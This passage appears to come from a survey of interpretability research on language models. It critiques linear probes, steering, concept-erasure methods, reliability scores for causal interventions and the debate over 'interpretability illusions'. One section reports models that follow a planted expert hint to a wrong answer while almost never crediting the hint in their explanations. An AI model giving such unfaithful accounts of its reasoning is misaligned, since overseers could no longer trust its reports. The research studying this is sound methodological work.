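Both numbers are positive, so on average the model answers "yes" in both cases, although it does distinguish them. A probe can find this difference by learning its own threshold, while the model's threshold is fixed at zero. A score based on answers alone would be close to chance.

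Part of the signal comes from a few attention heads. In Qwen3-8B, removing four heads eliminated about 40% of s, while removing random heads eliminated at most 3%. The researchers had selected the four heads by copying activity between versions of the problems with different vocabulary, so the heads' role does not depend on one set of words. In another test, they copied late hidden states from the original version of a problem into an equivalent version that the model had answered differently. This often restored the original answer, but a late state probably contains the answer itself, so the result is weak evidence about how the model reached it.

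The correct answer became harder to decode as the problems grew more complex. Errors on long chains may therefore occur instead because the model never works out the answer. The paper presents its probes and interventions as supporting evidence and does not claim to identify the complete mechanism.

Subtracting the same number from every score, 1.58 in this example, would correct a fixed preference for one answer. Ding and Zhang tried a standard method for recalibrating a model's probabilities, but it barely changed the gap they found. If that gap comes from a failure at the output stage, the failure must vary from problem to problem, for instance because common sense favors "yes" in one story and "no" in the next.

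Such failures may come from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training and finds that it mainly changed how their judgments draw on the hidden states, though in several cases it also changed whether those states contained the right answer. Ding and Zhang studied eight models that had all been through post-training, and they suggest that testing earlier versions would help show whether it caused the gap.

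### Readable from the start of training

If a property is decodable but has no effect, perhaps the model has not yet learned to use it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through eight stages of training. The study used four families of tasks and made three measurements at each stage:

1. How well a linear probe could read the target property.
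2. How well the model's own answer scores separated the two classes.
3. How much the answer changed when Xun added the probe's direction to the hidden state, compared with random directions of the same length.

The first two use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The table gives the results for the three largest models. Steering counts as having an effect if its result differs from the average result for random directions by at least two standard deviations.

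| Model | Probe, at all stages | Model's own answers, from low to high | Stages where steering had an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | at least 0.990 | 0.534 → 0.968 | steps 1,000 and 2,000 (wrong way) |
| Pythia-6.9B | at least 0.990 | 0.569 → 0.896 | none |
| Pythia-12B | at least 0.990 | 0.524 → 0.909 | step 2,000 (wrong way), step 8,000 (right way) |

Across all six models, steering had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and stage. Chance alone would produce about two apparent effects, so it could explain the single positive result, which had disappeared by step 16,000. The four negative results are harder to explain by chance because they all come from the first 2,000 steps.

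According to the paper's subtitle, representations "become readable before they become causal". It is well supported that they become readable, but they never become causal in the data, since steering is no more effective at the end of training than in the middle. The results therefore don't show a lag between the two.

Unused information also explains the late stages poorly. By the end of training, the 12-billion-parameter model's answers separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.909, so the model must have been using the property or something closely related to it. The steering result shows only that the model doesn't depend much on this direction at this layer. When two classes are almost perfectly separable, many directions will separate them, and nothing in the probe's training favors the one that later layers use.

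The length of the added vector may also matter. Xun used a length of 1 at every stage, but in the largest model the natural size of the component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16. The added vector was therefore about 26 times the natural size at the first stage and less than half of it at the last. An oversized vector might explain some of the early effects in the wrong direction. Xun also tried other strengths, but wherever steering had no effect, changing the strength made no difference.

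The probes already succeeded at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, when the larger models' answers were barely better than chance. The tasks contrast answer formats instead of testing logic, so the probes may have read the property more or less directly from the wording of the prompt. Running them on an untrained network would have tested this, but the earliest checkpoint in the study is step 1,000. A replication on two OLMo-2 models found the same ordering with smaller effects, and Xun rates it as weak.

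### Stricter controls than a random direction

Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that an intervention without a specific effect supports only the verdict "not established". The model could still use the property through a different set of directions, a nonlinear encoding or components outside the test. Researchers can narrow these possibilities by using measures of completeness to check separately whether the intervention changed the property at all.

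The same paper shows how an intervention that seems to work can mislead. It uses multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This hint made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but the models almost never attributed their answers to the expert when explaining them. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation that produces the explanation uses the hint.

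In one model, a fitted direction predicted the hint accurately (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Intervening on this direction had a larger effect in all three repetitions than intervening on a random direction drawn to match the spread of the hidden states. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels, which contain no information about the hint, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from the fitting procedure, not the identity of the hint.

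Ding and Zhang's projection test has a similar control, a direction learned from nonsense words. This direction removed almost a third of the difference between paired questions, while a random direction changed the difference by less than 1%. Xun's steering results and many of the experiments on logic have only random directions as controls, or no control direction.

### Accurate probes that measure two things

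High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a probe measures only the property in its name. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof. Suppose T is 1 if the property is present and 0 if not, and N is the same for some unrelated attribute. One probe computes T and another computes T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. With validity as T, plausibility as N and α = 0.5, the scores are:

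| Argument | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 1 | 1.5 |
| Valid, implausible | 1 | 1 |
| Invalid, plausible | 0 | 0.5 |
| Invalid, implausible | 0 | 0 |

Both probes rank every valid argument above every invalid one, so both have an AUROC of 1. Only the second probe's score changes when we make the conclusion more believable without changing the argument's form.

Klein looked for this problem in probes for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one experiment, Klein trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service, using reviews chosen so that the verdicts on service and food agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on reviews edited to change only the verdict on the food. Among the Qwen probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, the edits moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between reviews with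 good and bad service.

The probes learned this dependence from their training data. In ordinary product reviews, first-person writing is unrelated to whether the review is negative. When Klein selected training reviews so that first-person writing and negative sentiment usually went together, the sentiment probes began to respond to words like "I" and "my". When the two were unrelated in the training data, most of the effect disappeared.

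This matters for the validity vectors of Bertolazzi and colleagues, which do shift validity judgments but come from groups of arguments that also differ in plausibility. One remedy is to choose the probe that is most accurate on cases where the two properties disagree, such as valid arguments with implausible conclusions. In the restaurant experiment, this reduced the effect of the food edits from 69% to 54% of the gap, and to 34% when the candidates included probes trained after projecting out the food direction. Neither remedy reduced accuracy much.

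### When the label and the dataset coincide

Klein's remedy needs examples where the property and the confound disagree. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied a case where no such examples exist. They asked whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently, and took 250 problems for each from a separate dataset:

- Deduction, which draws necessary conclusions from premises: logic questions from LogiQA 2.0, with four options.
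- Induction, which generalises from observed patterns: science questions from ARC-Challenge, with four options.
- Abduction, which looks for the best explanation: pairs of observations from αNLI, with two options.

A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Another probe identified the dataset equally well, but the two tasks were the same, because the problems classed as deductive are exactly those from LogiQA. The researchers rightly conclude that the probe's success is no evidence of separate modes of reasoning.

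They go further and claim that the separation comes entirely from format. To show this, they used regression to predict each hidden state from its dataset, the number of options and the length of the response, then subtracted the prediction. Probes on the remainder scored about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

This result would have occurred whatever the hidden states contained, because dataset and label coincide exactly, so removing one also removes the other. Suppose the model has a separate mode for deduction, and one number in its hidden state is 5 for every deductive problem and 1 for all others. The regression subtracts each dataset's average, which is 5 for LogiQA and 1 for the others, leaving 0 everywhere. In general, this subtraction gives all three groups the same average, so a linear classifier can no longer tell them apart.

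The design therefore can't be used to distinguish format from reasoning, and it doesn't prove that only format is present. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal, and they suggest repeating it without the dataset as a predictor. That wouldn't settle the question either, because LogiQA and ARC also differ in subject matter and vocabulary, and the researchers could separate the two almost perfectly even though both have four options.

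One of the paper's other checks looks faulty. A classifier given only the number of options reportedly scored 33.3%, but it could have scored 66.7%, because the number of options identifies every αNLI problem and guessing "deduction" for the rest would be right half the time.

Sahoo and colleagues also compared the hidden states for the model's written reasoning with those for descriptions of the three modes. The closest description matched the intended mode for 42.5% of the solutions, which they interpret as a sign that the model uses a largely uniform strategy. But with several hundred solutions, 42.5% is about five standard errors above the 33.3% expected by chance, which suggests a weak difference between the modes or between the topics of the datasets.

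### Steering toward another kind of reasoning

Their causal experiment used at most 15 problems that the model had originally got wrong. Adding the difference between the average states of two modes corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well, so p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

With 15 problems and 20 random directions, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. The gap between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one problem. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the targeted direction would have had to beat all 20 random ones to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

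The outcome is also a poor test of the hypothesis, because there is no particular reason to expect that pushing the model from one mode of reasoning toward another would correct a wrong answer. If the model switched at random from a wrong answer to another option on a four-option question, it would be right a third of the time, which is close to the figure for random directions. A change in the kind of reasoning the model writes would be more relevant. The researchers describe this change as comparable for targeted and random directions, but with so few problems, that is again weak evidence against an effect.

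### Kinds of steps within the same solution

A better design takes all the labels from the same source. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, had three models solve mathematical problems and divided each solution into steps of eight kinds. These include recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts, doing arithmetic, and making a deduction, such as inferring that x ≥ 4 when x is an integer greater than 3. Since one solution contains several kinds of steps, a probe can't tell them apart by detecting which dataset the text came from.

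Position and wording could still give the label away, because models tend to extract information early on and state the answer last. The researchers therefore compared their probes with classifiers that saw only a step's relative position or only its words. These are the average AUROCs over the eight kinds:

| Model | Position only | Words only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
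| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

When Jeong and colleagues compared only steps from similar positions, the probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.916. The probes also performed well on steps containing words typical of a different kind (0.919 for Qwen3-8B). The researchers also compared steps of different kinds but similar wording with steps of the same kind but different wording. For all eight kinds, the probe's scores followed the kind of step more than the wording, although the effect was statistically clear for only five.

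This is much better evidence than 100% accuracy on three separate datasets. It doesn't contradict Sahoo and colleagues' doubts about modes of reasoning, because the eight kinds of steps are a different classification. The controls also don't fully rule out that the probes rely on wording. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so the text must contain most of what determines them. The baselines used only which words occur, not their order or the preceding steps, so a stronger text classifier might match the probes. GPT-5's labels also matched the human annotators' majority label on only 76.2% of a sample of 84 steps.

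Jeong and colleagues blocked the model's attention to earlier parts of the solution and found that this changed how the model's internal state at the start of a step encoded the kind of step. The earlier reasoning therefore influences the representation, but the experiment doesn't show that the representation influences what the model writes next. The probes still worked, though less well, on steps that contained factual errors, so they detect what kind of step the model is taking more than whether the step is sound.

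Researchers could test whether the model uses this information by shifting its state from "recall" to "deduction" just before a step. Suppose the model then derived something from the facts it already had, instead of quoting a formula, and did so more often than when its state was shifted along a direction fitted to scrambled labels. The representation would then help determine the next step. If nothing changed, the model might not use the information, or the intervention might have failed.

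## How completely and how selectively interventions work

To interpret whether a model's answer changes after an intervention, we need to know what the intervention did to the hidden states. We can't rely on the probe that guided the intervention to determine this, because it may have learned to detect the wrong property.

### Probes that rely on a second property

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a linear probe trained to detect one property can also rely on another, even when the first is perfectly readable on its own. The proof is for max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the two properties are correlated in those examples, the probe can move the boundary farther from them by using both. Logistic regression, a common choice for linear probes, approaches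 the same boundary if the classes are separable and training continues long enough.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first for validity and the second for plausibility, and four kinds of arguments are equally common:

| Argument | State | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Valid, implausible | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Invalid, plausible | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |
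| Invalid, implausible | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

A probe with weights (1, 0) measures only validity, and the nearest examples are 1 unit from its boundary. With weights (0.71, 0.71), every example is 1.41 units away, so max-margin training produces these weights, even though exactly half of the valid arguments and half of the invalid ones are plausible.

The erasure method INLP then deletes the probe's direction. Suppose a model judges only whether conclusions are believable, using the sign of the second number. Before the deletion, it was right about all four kinds of arguments, but now it can't tell in the top and bottom rows. A researcher using amnesic probing would take this loss of accuracy as evidence that the model used validity, which it never did. The two middle rows still encode validity. A second round of INLP would delete the remaining direction and leave (0, 0) everywhere.

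Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in practice. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on problems from MNLI to decide whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise, then used INLP to remove information about whether a problem contains negation words such as "nobody" or "never", which often accompany contradictions. They had trained the classifier only on examples with the same value of this property so that it would ignore negation, and removing the property should therefore have changed nothing. Instead, the classifier fell to random guessing at every nonzero level of correlation between negation and the correct answer. It did not fall that far when the two were uncorrelated, so the damage doesn't come just from deleting many directions.

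Stopping the removal early doesn't solve the problem. Using an artificial dataset where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, the researchers examined the classifier when its accuracy began to drop. Changing the irrelevant property in the text shifted its predictions by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. The researchers recommend testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the property, to check that the method does no harm.

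*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* found the opposite problem with INLP. Using it to remove the answer itself barely affected one RoBERTa model. Accuracy can therefore fall after erasure even if the model never used the property, or stay the same even if it did.

The proofs cover INLP and adversarial removal, which trains a model to hide a property from a classifier. Kumar and colleagues only conjecture that other methods based on probes fail in the same way. This left open whether interventions that flip a property have the same problem, and how badly each method fails in practice.

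### Validation probes and three scores

Canby and colleagues answer these questions with a second set of probes. Interventional probes guide the change to the hidden state, as usual, while validation probes only read the state before and after the change. The researchers train the two sets on different sentences. For the validation probes, they select sentences in which the target property is statistically independent of a bystander, a property that the intervention should not change. For the interventional probes, they keep the natural correlation between the two properties, because experimenters often can't remove it.

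Let p be the probabilities that the validation probe assigns to the values of the target after the intervention. If the intervention was meant to change the target to z′, then

completeness = p(z′)

Erasure has a different goal. A state without any information about the target should not favour any of its k values, so the ideal is an equal probability for each:

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · d(p, equal probabilities)

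Here d is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a property with two values, the formula becomes 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probability of either value.

Let q be the probabilities for the bystander. Then

selectivity = 1 − d(q_after, q_before) / (1 − min q_before)

where min q_before is the probability of the value that originally seemed least likely. The denominator is the largest change that was possible, which would have moved all the probability to that value. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

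reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose we flip validity in a hidden state and want plausibility to stay the same. The validation probe then gives the new value of validity a probability of 0.7, so completeness is 0.7. The probability that the conclusion is plausible falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a change of 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67. Reliability is 0.68.

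An intervention that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 but a completeness near 0, so its reliability is also near 0. Reliability therefore avoids a weakness of Davies and colleagues' competence score, which could make an ineffective intervention look almost perfect. However, the scores depend on good validation probes. If the plausibility probe gave the same output for every hidden state, every intervention would appear perfectly selective.

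### Six methods on one grammatical rule

The most detailed results come from an earlier version of the paper, in which Canby and colleagues tested only BERT. They used Wikipedia sentences with the verb blanked out, such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The target is the number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", which determines the correct verb form. The bystander is the number of "keys", which should not affect the verb. All interventions changed the hidden state at the blank.

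The researchers compared six methods. INLP and RLACE erase a property, AlterRep flips it using linear classifiers, and FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe. AutoAttack combines several techniques for fooling classifiers.

Each method has a setting for its strength, such as the number of deleted directions or the maximum change to each number. Stronger interventions were generally more complete and less selective. These are the scores in BERT's last layer at each method's most reliable setting:

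| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient methods usually changed the subject's number but also disturbed the other noun. The erasure methods disturbed it less but made much less of the intended change. PGD was less complete than FGSM, even though it takes many small steps instead of one and both methods had the same limit on the size of the change. Perhaps the extra steps exploit quirks of the interventional probe that the validation probe doesn't share.

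A selectivity of 0.7 or 0.8 is weak evidence that an intervention preserved the number of the bystander noun. In the test sentences, 81.5% of these nouns are singular. Suppose a validation probe initially assigns a probability of 1 to each noun's correct number, and an intervention destroys this information, so that the probe always assigns "singular" a probability of 81.5%. Selectivity would then be 0.815 for the singular nouns and 0.185 for the plural ones, an average of about 0.70. AlterRep scored only slightly higher. The real probe's initial predictions were less certain, which would raise this baseline further. Its accuracy was 88.4%, about seven points better than always answering "singular". The scores therefore don't show that AlterRep or the erasure methods preserved the bystander noun's number. The gradient methods scored so low that they must often have pushed the probe toward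 the wrong number.

### Effects on BERT's answers

Canby and colleagues also passed the altered states through BERT's output layer. Without an intervention, BERT preferred the correct verb form in 98.62% of sentences. With AlterRep, it almost always preferred the wrong form at most settings. The gradient methods could cause as many errors, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting. At those strengths, they were almost fully complete but much less selective.

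Across methods and settings, more reliable interventions mostly had larger effects, largely because they were more complete. The researchers see this as evidence that their scores are useful for choosing a method. The comparison between erasing and flipping is not quite fair, because even perfect erasure would have only about half the effect of a perfect flip. A perfect flip makes BERT choose the wrong form every time, which lowers accuracy by almost 99 percentage points. Perfect erasure should leave it guessing between two forms, a drop of about 49 points.

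The probe and the model's output are also likely to agree in the last layer, where the probe may detect little more than the upcoming verb, as with HDMI. Accuracy is weak evidence of selectivity here, because an intervention could scramble the grammatical number of "keys" without affecting the verb.

### Differences between layers

AlterRep was the most reliable method only in layers 10 to 12. In layers 1 to 9, all three gradient methods were more reliable. FGSM and PGD achieved their best scores in layer 4, and these were the highest for any method in any layer. INLP and RLACE were the least reliable methods in nearly every layer.

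Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number nonlinearly in its early and middle layers, where linear methods would miss part of it. In the last layer, the information has to be linearly readable because the output depends on it. A more flexible method can therefore improve little on a linear one there, and could do more damage to other properties. The validation probes were small neural networks, which might have favoured interventions guided by similar probes, but linear validation probes ranked the methods in the same order in each layer.

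However, the researchers measured the effect on BERT's answers only in the last layer. They ranked the methods in the other layers using validation probes that read the state immediately after the change, which later layers could undo. For example, if an experimenter makes the blank's state encode a plural subject in layer 4, the state for "boy" remains singular, and attention in layer 5 can copy the singular number back to the blank. A validation probe in layer 4 would indicate a complete intervention even if nothing remained of it by layer 12. Researchers could detect this by probing the state again in later layers.

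Likewise, if an experimenter changes a model's representation of "Fiona is cold" in one place, the model could derive the statement again from its states for the argument's premises.

### Why erasure scores badly

AlterRep starts from the directions that INLP finds, but its completeness in the last layer was 1.00, compared with 0.33 for INLP. For a property with two values, 0.33 means that after INLP, the validation probe still gave one value a probability of about 83% on average.

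INLP and RLACE may have left some information about the property intact, since they hide it only from linear classifiers and the main validation probes were nonlinear. With linear validation probes, both methods scored higher on completeness and lower on selectivity, as we would expect if some of the remaining information was encoded nonlinearly. They were still the least reliable methods in nearly all layers.

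Canby and colleagues favour the explanation that erasure produces states that correspond to no real input. Flipping the number of "boy" gives a state that should resemble the one for "boys". But no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural in the required sense, so an erased state has no natural counterpart. The validation probes were trained only on natural states and may be inaccurate on others.

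Erasure also has a much narrower target than flipping, so the same small error can lower its score far more. Suppose a validation probe computes the probability of "singular" as σ(100x), and a sentence starts at x = 1. Perfect erasure would move it to 0. But the validation probe's boundary differs slightly from the one INLP found, and the sentence ends up at 0.016. The probability of "singular" is still 0.83, so completeness is only 0.34 instead of 1. With the same error, AlterRep at a strength of α = 0.1, its most reliable setting in the experiment, moves the sentence to −0.084 instead of the intended −0.1. The probability of "plural" is still 0.9998.

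The score also depends on what probe output counts as perfect erasure. About 70% of the subjects in the test sentences are singular. If a validation probe with no information predicted "singular" with 70% probability, perfect erasure would score 1 − 2(0.70 − 0.5) = 0.60. Canby and colleagues see no reason to expect this, because neither the model nor the probe has been trained on altered states to fall back on such percentages. INLP and RLACE also scored well below 0.60, so the imbalance between singular and plural subjects cannot fully explain their low scores.

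Low completeness can therefore mean two things. After erasure, the probe might assign a probability of 83% to each subject's original number, which would show that the information is still there. Or it might assign 83% to "singular" for every sentence, which would show that the information is gone but the new state is not neutral. Completeness would be 0.34 in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers could train a new probe on the altered states. It would recover the subject's number in the first case but not in the second.

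A null result after erasure is weak evidence in both cases. If the information is still there, the model may keep using it. If every state now looks singular, the intervention has changed only the states for plural subjects, so a correct singular verb does not show that the model ignores number.

INLP and RLACE are the only erasure methods in the comparison. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* attributes some of the problems to random modifications that INLP introduces, and proposes mean projection and LEACE as replacements. These might be more selective, but they would still produce states with no natural counterpart.

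### Results on other models

The version of the paper published in December 2025 adds GPT-2 and three Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and its conclusions differ somewhat. A 2024 workshop version, *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, refers in its subtitle to "the Plight of Nullifying Interventions", meaning erasure. The published abstract no longer lists problems with erasure among the main findings and instead reports that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable than linear ones. BERT's late layers, where AlterRep did best, are an exception.

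Khorasani and colleagues used the same scores to evaluate HDMI, their method for intervening without a probe. On the same kind of Wikipedia sentences, they obtained these results in the last layer:

| Method | Llama-3-8B: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Pythia-70M: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
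| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

(An appendix gives PGD's reliability on Pythia-70M as 0.47. Its three scores there are identical to those for Llama, so this is probably a copying error.)

AlterRep is much better than the gradient methods on Llama and worse on Pythia-70M. The Llama result, from Khorasani and colleagues, goes against the general finding in the published paper by Canby and colleagues, but Canby and colleagues searched more thoroughly for good settings. They tried 29 limits on the size of a gradient step, from 0.005 to 5, and the best one for BERT was 0.112. Khorasani and colleagues list only 0.5, 1 and 10. Suitable limits depend on the scale of a model's hidden states, so smaller steps might have improved the gradient methods on Llama. The accuracy of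 the interventional probes also varied. It dropped to about 70% on some of the Pythia-70M tasks, which made the methods that rely on these probes unstable.

The same study includes grammatical tasks from CausalGym, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one property. Selectivity was exactly 1 on many of these tasks, but the bystander was the type of the most recent preposition, and some tasks contain no prepositions. If every sentence in a task has the value "none", a validation probe can learn to predict "none" regardless of the hidden state, and no intervention will appear to damage the bystander. For example, all four methods had perfect selectivity in both models on a task with sentences like "John walked because ___", where the intervention should change the next word from "he" to "she". On one task whose sentences do include prepositional phrases, FGSM's selectivity on Llama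 was 0.05.

Researchers have begun to adapt these requirements to other kinds of networks. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) studies networks that predict how an environment will develop. It requires an edit to produce the whole intended sequence of later states, and compares the results with those from no edit, a random edit and an edit toward the wrong target. A similar test would suit longer proofs. Changing "Fiona is cold" should also change each later conclusion that depends on it, and a validation probe for "cold" alone would not show whether it did.

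### Validity as the target

These comparisons concern grammatical properties, and none includes a logical task. A reader can identify most of these properties from one or two words. The validation probe for BERT's subject number was right 99.4% of the time, so there was little doubt that it could detect a successful flip. An argument's validity depends on how several statements relate to each other, and a probe that seems to detect validity may be detecting the wording of familiar argument forms.

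Making validity and plausibility independent in the training data would help, but it doesn't guarantee a validation probe that responds only to validity. The two properties were already independent in the table of four kinds of arguments, and the max-margin probe still gave them equal weight. If an intervention changes only the plausibility of the invalid, implausible argument, moving it from (−1, −1) to (−1, 2), the probe's score rises from −1.41 to 0.71 and the probe classifies the argument as valid. The intervention would then get credit for completeness even though it didn't change validity.

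Kumar and colleagues obtain cleaner probes by training on examples that all have the same value of the other property. In the table, the plausible arguments have the states (1, 1) and (−3, 1), which differ only in the first number, so a max-margin probe trained only on them would use validity alone. Researchers could train a second probe on the implausible arguments and check that the two agree. Neither step would remove unlabelled confounds, such as word position or the number of negations.

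AlterRep's selectivity on subject number may be a poor guide to how well a validity vector leaves plausibility unaffected, because the data behind the validity vector were more imbalanced. In the test sentences for BERT, the other noun was singular in about 86% of cases with a singular subject and 71% with a plural one, a difference of 15 points. The corresponding imbalance in plausibility behind Bertolazzi and colleagues' validity vector for Qwen2.5-32B was almost twice as large.

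Experimenters should report what the selectivity score would be if they deliberately erased the bystander. If the bystander has two equally common values and the probe starts out certain, erasing it would lower the probe's confidence to 50% but still give a selectivity of 0.5. Experimenters should also measure several bystanders separately, including plausibility, a general preference for "yes" and the truth of each premise, because an average could hide serious damage to one of them.

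Even perfect scores would not show whether later layers use the new value as they would use a natural one, because validation probes measure only the altered state, not the computation that follows.

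## Interventions that succeed by an unnatural route, and results that vary between runs

Suppose an experimenter changes a model's hidden states to encode "Fiona is not cold", and the model stops concluding that she is green. If no real text produces the altered state, later layers may reach the expected answer by processing that state in a way they never process real text. The result would then not show that the model normally infers "green" from "cold".

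Testing both versions of the Fiona argument makes such an accident less likely, since the unnatural route would have to remove "green" in one version and preserve it in the other. Testing both is less of a safeguard with distributed alignment search (DAS), because DAS looks for a subspace that produces the answers the causal model predicts, regardless of how the network reaches them.

### Dormant pathways

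*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, uses a network with three hidden numbers to illustrate the problem. For an input x, the hidden state (h₁, h₂, h₃) is (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + h₃ = x. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is "disconnected". The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is "dormant". Only the third carries the input to the output.

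Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and copy in part of its state for x = 5:

| What we copy | New state | Output | Distance from the nearest natural state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| The third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 2.83 |
| The component along (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.45 |

In the bottom row, the two states differ along the chosen direction only because their first numbers differ. But moving along this direction also changes the second number from 0 to 2, which adds 4 to the output. Copying either number alone would not change the output. Someone who saw only the outputs might conclude that the network stores its input in the first two numbers.

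Language models have plenty of room for such combinations. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. In GPT-2 small, this block computes 3,072 numbers per token and reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from its output.

The researchers tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John visit a store and John then hands some milk to someone, the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model keeps track of which name came first, and that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little to the task. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names inside this block and another in the hidden state after the layer. They then replaced the component along each direction with its value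 from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. The table shows how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured by the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the intended effect.

| What the researchers copied | Inside the feed-forward block | Hidden state after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS learned | 46.7% | 140.7% |
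| Only the part of it that affects later computation | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the hidden state, the middle row is an approximation based on what three important attention heads read.)

Most of the effect in the block disappears without the disconnected part, and copying the block's entire activity slightly strengthens the right answer. The learned direction therefore seems to create a signal that the block doesn't normally send. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. The direction in the hidden state passes these checks. The researchers consider hidden states generally safer because everything earlier layers have computed at a token passes through that token's hidden state.

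### The dispute over the word "illusion"

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls the direction in the feed-forward block an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions will be common in these blocks, but see them as facts about the geometry of a network's representations.

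The reply argues that the check in the middle row of the table would also reject genuine directions. In its three-number network, copying along only the part of the third number's direction that affects the output raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. But this result depends on leaving that part at its reduced length of 0.45. The original procedure rescales it to length 1, which raises the output to 5, so the genuine direction passes. A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would make the direction look worse, but it makes the direction look better. The misleading direction also passes, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects that output, so the small example can't show whether the check works. In GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs, the check did distinguish the two cases.

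Wu and colleagues also point out that there are two ways to describe how the small network copies its input, as in x − x + x. The original paper acknowledges that rotating the three hidden numbers exchanges the roles of the genuine and misleading directions, but replies that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix the activity of different components, such as the feed-forward block and the hidden state that bypasses it. This is a better reason to distinguish the two directions than the small network provides.

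Wu and colleagues consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak because copying the direction in the block changed only 4.2% of answers. They note that halving the logit difference can mean almost nothing, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so a decrease of 46.7% is roughly 1.6, which is substantial for one component. Their criticism is stronger for a second experiment, in which researchers looked for directions that change a fact, for example by making GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The researchers learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so a direction that merely carried over the other answer would have succeeded.

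The two groups disagree more about the word "illusion" than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, swaps in the hidden state after layer 8 changed the answer as predicted in about 70% of cases, while swaps inside the block did so in 4%. A dormant pathway doesn't matter if a researcher claims only that a subspace can control an answer, but success through such a pathway is no evidence that the model normally uses that subspace to reach the answer.

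### Leaving the natural range

In the small network, even copying the third number produced a state that no input can produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this is common. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first number of (r, 0) with the second number of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the origin and therefore outside the disc. The researchers prove that, for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes, enough swaps of this kind will produce some states outside the natural range.

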